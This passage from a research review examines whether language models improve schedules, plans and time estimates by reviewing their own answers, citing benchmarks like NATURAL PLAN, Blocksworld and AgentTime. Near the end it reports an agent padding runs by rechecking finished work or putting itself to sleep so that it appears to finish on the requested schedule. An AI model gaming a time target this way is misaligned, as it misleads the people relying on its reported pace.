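| Extra Hard, multiple choice | 12.75 | 13.25 | 21.75 | 52.25 | 20% | 38% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 78.0 | 12% | 77% |

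On the formulas, Haiku's second pass fixed about three quarters of its wrong answers and made none of its right answers wrong. On the multiple-choice tasks from Extra Hard, its score barely changed, but about a quarter of its answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the strangest case, Haiku first answered 22 of the 200 questions correctly. On review it got 17 of those wrong and 22 others right, raising its total to 27, which is not a statistically significant increase. Haiku appears to have answered the exam again with little regard for its first attempt, rather than correcting its mistakes. The review was almost worthless for checking a single answer, since a correct first answer had about a three in four chance of becoming wrong.

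GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 rated the 23 kinds of task in the Extra Hard collection for ease of verification and for reasoning. The ease-of-verification ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the average gain, and the reasoning ratings had a correlation of 0.54 (1 would be perfect agreement in ranking). Initial accuracy on a task had almost no relation to the gain.

These correlations are for averages over five models, and the pattern was less consistent for individual models. Ease of verification correlated at 0.68 with Haiku's gains but only 0.13 with Gemini 3 Pro's. There were also exceptions among the tasks. The largest gain, 16.2 points, was on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who owns what. The judges rated these as hard to verify but very demanding in reasoning. The largest loss, 4.3 points, was on recommending films, which they rated low on both ease of verification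 and reasoning demand.

Two of the tasks involve time and so are closer to scheduling. Time Arithmetic gained 12.7 points and Temporal Sequence gained 4.0, but both have answers that follow from the question. Estimating how long a migration will take is in some ways more like recommending a film, because the answer depends on loose knowledge of similar cases and the reviewer has little to check it against. This is only an analogy, but it gives no reason to expect that reviewing an estimated duration will improve it.

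The gains on the formulas may come partly from the review prompt. The first prompt explained the rules and asked for a solution that satisfied every clause of the formula. The review prompt also told the model how to verify a solution, by going through the clauses one at a time. Stav and colleagues made sure that the review prompt contained no new facts about the problem, but a method of checking can also help. If the first prompt had included it, the first answers might have been better and the gain smaller. They also did not compare the second pass with asking the model several times. Their results show that a careful review can improve answers to such problems, but not that it is the best use of the extra computation.

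### Training models to correct themselves

All of these experiments changed only the prompts. Another approach is to train a model to make better revisions. Kamoi and colleagues found that this could work with enough data, but many of the methods they reviewed needed more than 100,000 examples of feedback.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, a method that uses reinforcement learning instead of ready-made corrections. The model is rewarded for good attempts, so it can learn from the mistakes it actually makes. After this training, a second attempt raised the model's accuracy on a set of difficult math problems by 4.4 percentage points. The model fixed 14.5 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 9.5 per cent for the untrained version. The training mainly taught the model when to leave an answer alone, as switches from right to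 wrong fell from 15.8 to 1.4 per cent.

The paper also tested a rival method that trained the model on pairs of answers. It worked nearly as well as SCoRe for repairing a given set of faulty programs, but it made the model worse at revising its own programs. Evidently, a model that can fix errors it is given may still be poor at reviewing its own work. So a company that tests a model on old schedules with planted mistakes could overrate how well it reviews its own schedules.

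*Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two later methods. S²R uses reinforcement learning to teach models to verify and correct their answers, and STaSC trains small models on data they generate themselves.

Kamoi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning needs a reasonable way of scoring answers, which many tasks lack. For schedules, a program could reward a model for removing clashes between dates, but rewarding it for realistic durations would require records of many finished projects. Training on those records would presumably improve the first estimates too, by adding information the original model did not have.

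### Models that already check their work

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, often questioning and revising their steps. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early example. If a model has already checked its reasoning this way, a further review may find little more to correct.

Stav and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the small gains of Gemini Pro, a name they use for two reasoning models, Gemini 3 Pro and, after Google withdrew access to it, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second pass improved their scores by only 1.1 to 1.4 points, except on the formulas. On the open answers, Gemini 3 Pro changed very little. It corrected 1.8 per cent of all answers and made 0.4 per cent wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro made many more changes on Humanity's Last Exam, but it corrected 10.6 per cent and made 9.3 per cent wrong, so its score barely changed.

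Wan and colleagues found losses in accuracy instead. They tested two reasoning models from early 2025, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on number puzzles, word sorting, chess problems and two math competitions. The table shows the average percentage of right answers after one revision.

| Type of second pass | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 73 | 69 |
| Plain revision | 72 | 63 |
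| Self-Refine | 70 | 61 |
| Reflexion | 72 | 55 |
| Checklist of yes-or-no questions | 49 | 45 |
| Summary of the task, then a new answer | 78 | 72 |

The very low figure for o3-mini with a checklist is partly due to one test, the Game of 24, on which its score fell from 87 per cent to zero. A drop to zero may reflect a technical problem, such as answers in the wrong format. On the other four tests, its average still fell from about 70 to 61.

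Self-critique can also fail on tasks that look easy to verify, such as the Game of 24. The player has to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, and checking a solution takes one short calculation. Kamoi and colleagues say verification should be easy on this task, yet with Self-Refine, DeepSeek-R1 corrected 5 per cent of all its answers and changed 38 per cent from right to wrong. This may be because an easy check helps only if the model carries it out. Stav and colleagues' prompt for the formulas spelled out the check, whereas a general request for criticism leaves the model to decide what to look at.

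The last row of the table is Wan and colleagues' own method, Self-Thought. The model writes a structured summary of the problem, covering its quantities, constraints and type, and then works out a new solution from the summary instead of criticizing its first answer. This was the only type of second pass that improved both models' averages. The gains are modest, and the math competitions had only 30 problems each, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. A model could also write such a summary before its first answer, which would be the fairer comparison by Kamoi and colleagues' standard. That comparison might show that the benefit comes from a better description of the task and not from revising.

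The equivalent for a planner would be to have the model list all the tasks, dependencies and fixed dates in the brief, then rebuild the schedule from that list. This could well expose the overlap between migration and testing, but not the missing approval.

### What right and wrong leave out

A score that counts only right and wrong answers cannot show whether a revision has made a plan more realistic. Nearly all duration estimates would count as "wrong both times", even if the revision had brought them closer to the actual duration. The size of the error matters for durations, but the differences between wrong options can be ignored on Humanity's Last Exam, where 78 per cent of Haiku's answers were wrong both times.

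Tyen and colleagues' finding about repair is also less encouraging for estimates than for puzzles. The models they tested could often fix a wrong step once they were given its location, because the puzzle determined the correct step. A model told only that its 5-day estimate is wrong can produce a different number, but the brief may not determine whether that number should be 3 or 12.

Stav and colleagues included three word games with graded scores: Wordle, Hangman and Codenames. In Wordle, a player earns more for guessing the word in fewer turns. Scores rose in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and game, although only five of the increases were significant. So a second pass can sometimes make an answer somewhat better. But a move in a game is a choice between strategies, and Wordle and Hangman also give clues about the hidden word after each guess. A model that revises its estimate of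 a migration's length before work begins gets no such clues.

The results on logical formulas carry over best because the question contains every condition a solution must meet, just as the brief contains the rule about testing. They support asking a model to check such rules one by one.

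## Experiments on schedules and plans that can be checked

Several groups have tested self-critique on schedules and plans, in which the model has to check dates, travel times or the order of steps. Their results conflict. Reviewing trip plans made every tested model less accurate, while reviewing block-stacking plans raised one model's accuracy from about 50 to 89 per cent. Differences in what the researchers told the reviewing model explain much of the conflict.

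### Trips, meetings and calendars

*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on three everyday planning tasks. In trip planning, the model has to order visits to between 3 and 10 European cities, using only direct flights and being in certain cities on certain dates. In meeting planning, it tries to see as many friends as possible in one day in San Francisco, given where and when each is free and how long the drives take. In calendar scheduling, it looks for a half hour or hour when two to seven people are all free. The prompt supplies all the flights, driving times and calendars, as well as the length of each stay or meeting, so the model never has to estimate a duration.

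A program extracts the dates, places and times from the model's answer, compares them with a reference plan, and counts only a complete match as correct. This is fair if each problem has a single solution, which Zheng and colleagues tried to ensure by adding constraints. But one of their calendar examples has several solutions. It asks for any half hour that suits two people. One is free all day and the other has six free half hours, so any of the six would work, but the reference answer is the first. If a reviewer moved this meeting from 9:30 to 10:00, the plan would still be valid, but the program would count the change as turning a right answer into a wrong one.

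The models received five solved examples before each problem. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest score on trip planning, with 34.8 per cent correct, and on calendar scheduling, with 48.9 per cent. GPT-4 had the highest score on meeting planning, with 47.0 per cent. Every model scored below 5 per cent on trips with ten cities.

Zheng and colleagues then tested self-correction on the trips. They gave each model the task and its proposed plan, and asked it to identify and correct any error, or to repeat the plan if it found none. Accuracy fell for every model, and it fell more for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro than for GPT-3.5. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the stronger models may be overconfident when they correct their own work. The pattern could also arise because GPT-3.5 had only 7.3 per cent of its plans right to begin with, so its accuracy could not fall far. If every model turned half of its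 correct plans into wrong ones and fixed none, accuracy would fall by less than 4 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and by more than 17 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### A rule that the reviewer never saw

An example in the paper shows how these reviews went wrong. The task is to plan a 14-day trip with 5 days in Helsinki, 5 in Barcelona and 6 in Florence, where the traveller wants to meet a friend between day 9 and day 14. These stays add up to 16 days. The correct plan fits them into 14 by counting each travel day in both cities, with Helsinki on days 1 to 5, Barcelona on days 5 to 9 and Florence on days 9 to 14.

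GPT-4's critique was that the stays added up to 15 days, longer than the trip. Its new plan cut Helsinki to 4 days and Florence to 5, which broke two of the traveller's requests. Gemini 1.5 Pro's critique was that day 5 appeared twice. In its new plan, the traveller leaves Florence on day 12 and flies to Helsinki on the last day of the trip, with no time left to see it. GPT-3.5's critique was that the stay in Florence began on day 10. This is not true of the correct plan, so GPT-3.5 either got the dates wrong or was reviewing a different first answer. Its new plan ran to day 15.

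The objections from GPT-4 and Gemini are reasonable for a reader who has only the task, because the task does not include the rule that travel days count twice. The solved examples in the first prompt show this rule, but the review prompt contained no examples, so the second pass had less information than the first. Kamoi and colleagues criticized earlier studies for the opposite flaw, in which the review prompt was more helpful than the first prompt.

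The examples seem to matter a great deal. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on trips from 2.7 per cent with one solved example to 39.9 per cent with 800. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) shows a model's reasoning about a similar trip, in which the stays in six cities total 23 days but the trip lasts only 18. The reasoning identifies the excess, considers whether the stays must overlap, and then refers to the examples.

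So the experiment cannot show how well these models would have reviewed trip plans if they had known the rule. It also shows a risk for ordinary schedules, which depend on unwritten conventions too. For example, a company might allow a task to start on the day the previous one ends. A model that does not know this could report a nonexistent conflict and reschedule much of the project to fix it.

### Newer models on the same tasks

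Models have improved greatly on these problems since 2024. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested 50 problems of each kind three times. The table shows the percentage of first answers that were correct.

| Model | Calendars | Meetings | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.9 | 85.3 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0 | 84.4 | 98.4 |

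Another language model, GPT-5-mini, graded whether each plan matched the reference, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 meeting plans three times, the scores differed by up to 12 points.

GPT-5.4's score of 5.3 per cent on trips probably has more to do with the benchmark's convention for counting travel days than with planning. La Malfa and colleagues found that two related models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, counted a travel day only in the city of departure. The researchers consider the benchmark's convention ambiguous and sometimes unrealistic.

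They also built a system in which language models translate the task into a formal planning language and a conventional planning program then solves it. With GPT-5.4, this raised the success rate on a disguised version of Blocksworld from 33.3 to 100 per cent. On trip planning, the rate went from 5.3 to 3.3 per cent, which is no real change. A planning program follows the rules it receives, so it cannot correct a mistranslated travel-day rule. Likewise, a program that checks schedules would not flag a missing approval from the security officer unless somebody had entered that rule.

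*SETS* (2025), which combines repeated sampling with self-verification and self-correction, comes closest to repeating the 2024 review test. It reached 68.5 ± 3.0 per cent on the trip problems. Sampling many plans and using the model's own verification to choose among them, without correction, reached 60.6 ± 9.7 per cent, so the advantage of adding correction is uncertain. Self-Refine did substantially worse than *SETS*, though it used far less computation. These results suggest that self-correction does not necessarily ruin trip plans, but they do not isolate the effect of reviewing a plan once.

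Revision can also leave obvious faults in a plan, even when they violate constraints that can be checked. In an example from *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025), a trip plan produced by repeated revision has the right number of days, but it leaves out a show in Madrid that the traveller wanted to see and includes a flight that does not exist.

Gemini 3 Flash is 98.4 per cent accurate, so a general review of its answers helps only if the share of wrong answers the review corrects is more than 61 times the share of correct answers it makes wrong.

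### Wrong plans approved, right plans rejected

Formal puzzles have no unwritten conventions, because the prompt defines every legal move. Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld puzzles. The model judged its own plans and had up to 15 rounds per puzzle to write one that it approved.

GPT-4 solved 40 puzzles with a single attempt, 55 with self-critique, and 88 when its plans were reviewed by VAL, a program that follows each move and reports illegal ones. A checker like VAL is called *sound* because it approves only valid plans. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that even the rise from 40 to 55 may come partly from the extra attempts rather than the criticism.

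Stechly and colleagues extended the experiment to other tasks. In graph colouring, the model assigns a colour to each point in a network so that connected points never match. Scheduling meetings is a similar problem, where time slots are the colours and any two meetings that share a participant are connected. Mystery Blocksworld is the block-stacking puzzle with misleading words replacing the normal terms. The table gives GPT-4's results in per cent. In the column for repeated tries, GPT-4 received the original question up to 15 times, with no criticism, until a sound checker accepted an answer.

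| Task | Single answer | Self-critique | Sound checker reports first error | Repeated tries with sound checker | Wrong answers GPT-4 approved | Right answers GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 | 10.4 | 20.7 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 | 6.5 | 95.8 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 0.5 | 97.1 |

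The two papers found opposite faults in GPT-4's reviewing. In 2023 it approved most of the invalid plans left at the end of the loop. In the later test it approved fewer than one in five invalid Blocksworld plans, which supports the suspicion that the earlier count exaggerated the problem. GPT-4 did more damage in that test by rejecting correct answers. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, often because of connections that did not exist, and then usually replaced them with worse answers. In the Game of 24, it sometimes correctly calculated a total of 24 but still called the answer wrong.

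If the model wrongly approves the schedule, the overlap between migration and testing remains. Wrongly rejecting a sound schedule can be worse, because the model may rearrange it to fix a clash that doesn't exist.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the criticism hardly matters, as long as the checker is sound and the model has enough attempts. The table supports this for three of the tasks, but less so for Blocksworld, where GPT-4 reached 60 per cent when the checker reported only that a plan was wrong and 87 per cent when it also reported the first error. The 2023 experiment, on 50 puzzles, showed a smaller difference in the same direction, 74 against 86 per cent. Blocksworld resembles a schedule more than the other tasks do, since its steps depend on one another, so pointing to the entry that fails in a schedule may well help.

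### Checking one step at a time

The most favourable results come from *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, a Google DeepMind study. Its loop is much like the earlier ones, with at most ten rounds of criticism. VAL scores the final plan but gives the model no feedback.

The main difference is in the review prompt, which contains the definition of every legal move and tells the model to do three things for each move in the plan:

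1. Find the move's preconditions in the definition. To pick up a block, for example, the hand must be empty, and the block must be on the table with nothing on top of it.
2. Check whether each precondition is true at that point.
3. Apply the move and write down the resulting state, which the model uses to check the next move.

In an example from the paper, the model has stacked block 3 on block 2 and block 5 on block 3. The plan's ninth step is to pick up block 2. When the model reviews the plan, it lists that step's preconditions, finds from the sixth step that block 3 is on top of block 2, and rejects the plan. The next plan tries to lift block 3 while block 5 is still on it, and the model rejects that too. It detects these errors, which aren't visible in either step alone, because it has recorded what the earlier moves did.

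The table shows the percentage of problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro solved. In Logistics the model delivers packages by truck and plane, and in Mini-Grid it guides a robot through rooms that contain keys. The last column shows the results when VAL decided whether a plan needed another attempt.

| Problems | First plan | After self-critique | VAL as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 49.8 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
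| Blocksworld, 3 to 7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Logistics, harder | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 |
| Mini-Grid, harder | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |

On several of these sets, the model's own reviews did nearly as well as a sound checker. On the harder Logistics problems, Gemini solved only 38.8 per cent even when VAL reviewed its plans, so most of the failures there came from an inability to write a valid plan rather than to review one. The gain on the harder Mini-Grid problems is small enough to be due to chance.

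### Why the results disagree

The DeepMind researchers tested how much explicit rules matter by removing parts of the review prompt. They used 1,000 Blocksworld puzzles of 3 to 7 blocks, and Gemini's first plans were right for about 56 per cent of them.

| Review prompt | Correct after up to ten rounds of criticism | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of moves and three-step check | 79.5% | 6,100 |
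| Three-step check, no definition | 74.4% | 5,800 |
| Only told to verify each action | 64.0% | 4,100 |
| Only told to evaluate the plan, reasoning step by step | 57.5% | 3,400 |

With the least specific prompt, the second pass produced almost no gain. The model, puzzles and maximum number of rounds were the same throughout, so the instructions account for most of the gain. The request in *NATURAL PLAN* to identify any error resembles the prompt in the last row much more than the one in the first.

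The number of calls suggests that this happened because the model usually approved its first plan when given the least specific prompt, even though it could have kept trying. Each round takes two calls, one for the plan and one for the review, so the full prompt led to about three rounds per puzzle and the least specific one to fewer than two.

More attempts are therefore useful only if the reviewer can tell good plans from bad ones. Suppose a new plan has a probability *p* of being right, and the reviewer approves right plans with probability *c* and wrong ones with probability *w*. If the model keeps writing new plans until one is approved, the share of approved plans that are right is

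*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

If *p*, the share of the model's plans that are right, is 50 per cent and the reviewer approves every right plan, then 83 per cent of approved plans are right when the reviewer approves a fifth of the wrong ones, but only 53 per cent when it approves nine tenths of them. If the reviewer approves right and wrong plans at the same rate, the share of approved plans that are right stays at *p*, however many attempts the model makes.

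The formula assumes that all problems are equally difficult, which makes it too optimistic. With the error rates that Stechly and colleagues measured for Blocksworld, it predicts about 75 per cent, but GPT-4's loop reached only 55 per cent. One likely reason is that on a hard problem the model writes one wrong plan after another until the reviewer accepts one.

The number of attempts cannot explain why the DeepMind results on Blocksworld are better than the earlier ones, since the earlier loops allowed up to 15 rounds. It may explain part of the difference from *NATURAL PLAN*, which allowed one revision, but much of the DeepMind gain came in the first round of criticism.

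Voting among several critiques helped further. On the puzzles with 3 to 7 blocks, using a critique prompt with solved examples, a single critique per round gave 79.7 per cent, two gave 84.5 and five gave 84.6. A tie counted as a rejection, so with two critiques both had to approve the plan. This rule suits a reviewer that usually errs by approving bad plans, as Gemini did. It would not have helped GPT-4 with graph colouring, where the reviewer already rejected nearly everything. Two critiques took about twice as many model calls as one.

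The benefit of the three-step check also depends on the model. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0 to 89.5 per cent on the puzzles with 3 to 5 blocks, and GPT-4o from 42.8 to 64.2. Gemma 2, a smaller model with 27 billion parameters, did not improve on Blocksworld and improved only modestly on Logistics, evidently because it could not apply the list of rules reliably.

A capable model also does not guarantee that self-critique will help much. The DeepMind researchers also ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with prompts from the Arizona State group. When the puzzles were in ordinary English, self-critique raised its accuracy only from 18.5 to 19.2 per cent. A version that added step-by-step reasoning raised it from 20.3 to 29.7 per cent. When the puzzles were in a formal planning language, the same two versions produced gains of 7 and 26 percentage points. Most people write their schedules in ordinary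 language, so they may see smaller gains than the largest in this study.

The review prompt that produced the 89.3 per cent result included solved examples whose verdicts the researchers had checked with VAL, so that result was not entirely free of outside help. The examples made almost no difference on 3 to 7 blocks, however, where the result was 79.7 per cent with them and 79.5 per cent without them.

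A more serious reservation is that the first prompt told the model to provide only the plan, without additional text, whereas the review had it write out the state after every move. Some of the gain may come from the model being allowed to write out its reasoning at all. By Kamoi and colleagues' standard, a fair comparison would let the model do the same working before its first answer. The researchers suggest combining their method with better ways of producing the first plan.

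Other ways of improving the first plan can be effective. In *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Gemini 1.0 on optimal solutions to Blocksworld puzzles. It solved 96 per cent of the puzzles with 3 to 7 blocks in one attempt, compared with 79.5 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro after self-critique. But such training needs thousands of solved puzzles, and a company planning a database project is unlikely to have anything comparable.

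Newer models may need no review on such puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97 per cent of La Malfa and colleagues' Mystery Blocksworld problems on its first attempt. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* also reports only marginal gains from further self-correction in models that already check their work while reasoning, although it did not test schedules.

### The same check on a project schedule

The three-step check adapts easily to the database project. For each task, the model lists what the brief requires before the task can start, checks whether those requirements are met on the start date, and records what is finished afterwards.

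| Task | Required by the brief | Met at the start? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, days 1 to 6 | Nothing | Yes | Design finished at the end of day 6 |
| Migration, days 7 to 11 | Nothing | Yes | Migration finished at the end of day 11 |
| Testing, days 10 to 15 | Finished migration | No, migration is still running on day 10 | None, because the check fails |

The model can now move testing to days 12 to 17 and run the check again. The second check is worthwhile because moving one task can create a clash with a later one. The evidence favours a second pass for this kind of fault, which fits Stav and colleagues' finding that answers gain more from review when they are easy to verify.

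Everyday schedules don't come with a definition of legal moves, so someone has to write the rules down first. In *PlanGEN* (2025), one component lists a problem's constraints and another checks the proposed plan against them. *Roles with Rails* (2026) includes explicit calendar checks, such as whether a meeting has the required length and avoids everyone's existing appointments. It also specifies that a meeting may start at the moment another ends. The database schedule needs a similar rule, because "day 11" could mean the start or the end of that day. With the rule in both prompts, the reviewer is less likely to repeat the mistake that GPT-4 and Gemini made with the trip to Florence.

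The check does not catch the missing approval, because the brief lists no requirement for migration. The durations also pass, and a more careful check of them would not help. In Blocksworld, the model can work out the next state with certainty because the definition of a move determines its result. But the statement that migration will be finished at the end of day 11 comes from the 5-day estimate itself, so the check assumes that the estimate is right.

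Suppose the schedule allowed only 1 day for the migration. Design would run from day 1 to day 6, migration would happen on day 7, and testing would run from day 8 to day 13. This schedule would still meet every requirement in the brief. So would a 30-day schedule with the durations the team actually needed, which were 9, 12 and 9 days. Even a sound checking program would therefore accept both the 13-day plan and the 30-day plan.

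## Time estimates compared with measured durations

An estimate of 5 days for the migration can only be judged with certainty once the work is finished, because no rule in the brief determines how long it will take. Researchers have compared many first estimates by language models with measured times. A direct test of self-review would ask a model for an estimate, have it review that estimate without new information, and compare both versions with the measured time. No published test of this kind has been found, although one may exist.

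First estimates are still informative because they show whether models tend to guess too high or too low. A reviewer who suspects that a plan is too optimistic will add time, which helps only if the plan was too short. Whether the plan was too short may depend on whose time the model is estimating. One schedule can contain both the model's *own runtime*, which is the clock time it needs for a task such as writing a program that copies the customer records, and the duration of a human project, which is the time the company's team needs.

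### How long the model itself will take

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a short piece of code or summarizing a text, and then timed them. The tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.11 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.60 times. Two small open models tended to underestimate, with median estimates of 0.55 times the actual duration for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 times for Qwen3-8B. The paper's headline claim that estimates overshoot by 4 to 7 times is therefore too broad.

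The models could identify the longer of two tasks when the difference was obvious, and they were nearly always right about pairs picked at random. Garikaparthi then put together 26 harder pairs, including 11 in which the task that looked more difficult finished sooner. In one of them, a programming task rated "hard" took 9.4 seconds and a logic puzzle rated "medium" took 10.1. GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of these 11 pairs (18 per cent), while the other three models scored between 45 and 55 per cent. GPT-5's result suggests that it judged duration by apparent difficulty, but the evidence is thin. Random guessing does this badly about 3 per cent of the time, and at least one of four models guessing independently would do so about 12 per cent of the time.

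A model has little to base such an estimate on. Garikaparthi points out that the same 200 tokens of code (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes) might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a home computer, and that the model can't tell from the prompt which one it is running on. Similarly, it doesn't know how fast the company's team works.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) extends the comparison to longer work and newer systems. It tests agents, which are language models that can use software tools, for example to run programs and edit files. Three agents forecast how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, ranging from exam questions to programming and research jobs that can take hours. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra worked in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and Fable 5.1 worked in Claude Code. Each agent did the tasks in separate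 sessions, with no time limit.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median runtime | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Average ratio of forecast to runtime | about 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Typical miss in either direction | 3.8 times | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |
| Slope | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

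The typical miss treats a forecast of 5 minutes and one of 20 as equally wrong for a 10-minute task, since both are off by a factor of two. The slope measures how strongly forecasts respond to the length of the task. It is the β in

log(forecast) = α + β × log(runtime)

A slope of 1 means forecasts grow in proportion to runtime, and a slope of 0 means they don't respond to it. With a slope of 0.89, a task that takes 10 times as long gets a forecast about 8 times as long. So all three agents' forecasts track task length, and much of Sol's larger error is a steady overestimate.

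Dividing all of Sol's forecasts by three would remove the overestimate. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, Sol's typical error would fall from a factor of 3.8 to about 2.6, the same as Fable 5.1's. But the factor of three comes from the measured runs, which Sol would not have when reviewing its own forecast. Some of the remaining error may also be unpredictable, because an agent can take different amounts of time on the same task and each agent ran each task only once.

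The slopes also depend on the mix of tasks. In a preliminary study with earlier models, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used only ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. The slopes were 0.24 for Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. Both models estimated roughly an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus 4.8 looked well calibrated because its runs happened to average 85 minutes. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so its forecasts were about four times too high.

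The studies used different models, and in the preliminary one each agent gave its forecast in the same session as the work, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, telling an exam question from a day of programming is presumably easier than ranking similar programming jobs. Garikaparthi's results on random and matched pairs also suggest this. The three tasks in the database project each take several days, so ranking them is closer to the harder case.

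### More information, and requests to take longer

A second pass gives a model another chance to use the information it has, but even additional information may not improve its estimates. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol forecast how long they would take on ProgramBench tasks. The agents made forecasts from the task prompt alone, from the prompt and any documentation, and with access to the working environment and its tools. The extra material did not consistently reduce either agent's error. It made Sol's forecasts longer, although both agents already tended to overestimate the time they needed.

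This study compared forecasts made with different amounts of information and did not test revision. A review might do something that the extra documents did not, such as breaking the job into steps and estimating the time for each. But if reading the documentation doesn't reliably improve a forecast, there is little reason to expect that rereading the forecast would.

A forecast can also come true because the agent stops at the predicted time, even if it misjudged how long the task needs. In the main *AgentTime* experiment, agents had to work on a task for a set period. Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of its runs, Sol in 39 per cent and Fable 5.1 in only 4 per cent. Astra's typical deviation from a requested time was a factor of 1.18, compared with 2.9 for its own forecasts, so stopping on time is evidently a different skill from predicting how long a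 task needs.

Some of Astra's punctuality came from filling time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko classified 158 of its runs and found that it rechecked earlier work in 74 of them and, in another 14, put itself to sleep after it appeared to be finished. Rechecking may be useful, but sleeping only uses up time. So if a revised schedule gives an agent an hour for the migration script and the agent takes an hour, that doesn't show that the revision was realistic. Running the forecast and the work in separate, fresh sessions avoids this problem, because the agent doing the work has no forecast to match.

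### Too many minutes, too few tokens

Agents err in the opposite direction when they estimate how many tokens they will use, which matters because providers charge by the token. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) tested eight models on 500 real software problems from SWE-bench. Before attempting a task, the agent could inspect the code and had to divide the job into stages and estimate the tokens it would need. Most of each model's estimates were too low, and the highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39.

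Much of the underestimate was in input tokens, the text the agent reads. An agent rereads its growing record of the work at each step, and the actual totals ran into the millions while the predictions stayed small. Putting more effort into the estimate did not reliably improve it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on predicting as on the tasks, yet other models predicted more accurately.

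The closest thing to a test of revised estimates also mostly concerns tokens. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents doing tasks, then replayed each record up to successive points. At each point, they told the same model how much it had used and asked it either to estimate a range for what it still needed or to declare the task impossible. They tested five models on a box-pushing puzzle, web research, software repairs and a simulated warehouse, where the budget covered money, weeks and storage space instead of tokens.

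In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the estimates were too low more often than too high. Lin and colleagues report that the estimates changed as the work progressed but did not reliably become more accurate. On tasks that the agents completed, the predicted ranges contained the actual figure about half of the time at best, and much less often for most combinations.

These revisions were not intrinsic self-critique, because each new estimate came with a longer record of what had happened. *TokenCast* (2026) also uses updated forecasts based on the steps an agent has completed. A model that reviews its plan before the work begins has no such record. If agents often fail to correct an estimate even when they can see how the work is going, there is little reason to expect more from a review without that evidence.

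The studies of minutes and of tokens mostly used different models and tasks, so they don't show that one agent makes both errors on the same job. But they do give a reason not to rely on general advice to a reviewer, because telling it that its estimates tend to be too optimistic would be right about tokens in these experiments but wrong about minutes.

### Estimating the duration and quality of finished work

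Estimating a duration should be easier after the work is done, since the agent no longer has to predict anything. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long their finished runs of 23 tasks had taken. With the ordinary session record available, Sol's answers were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time from the record, Sol's typical error grew to a factor of 5.38, while Fable 5.1's and Astra's reached about 2.6. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from exam questions. Without those, the typical error was a factor of 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable 5.1.

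The accurate answers depended heavily on clues in the logs, such as file dates, build times and messages giving the seconds a test had taken. Many agents searched the logs for clock readings, which are external feedback even when they are already in the conversation. Without such clues, the models tested by Garikaparthi did badly. GPT-4o's estimate was about 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8 seconds, and in a small test with agents its estimate was 30 seconds for tasks that had run for 10 minutes.

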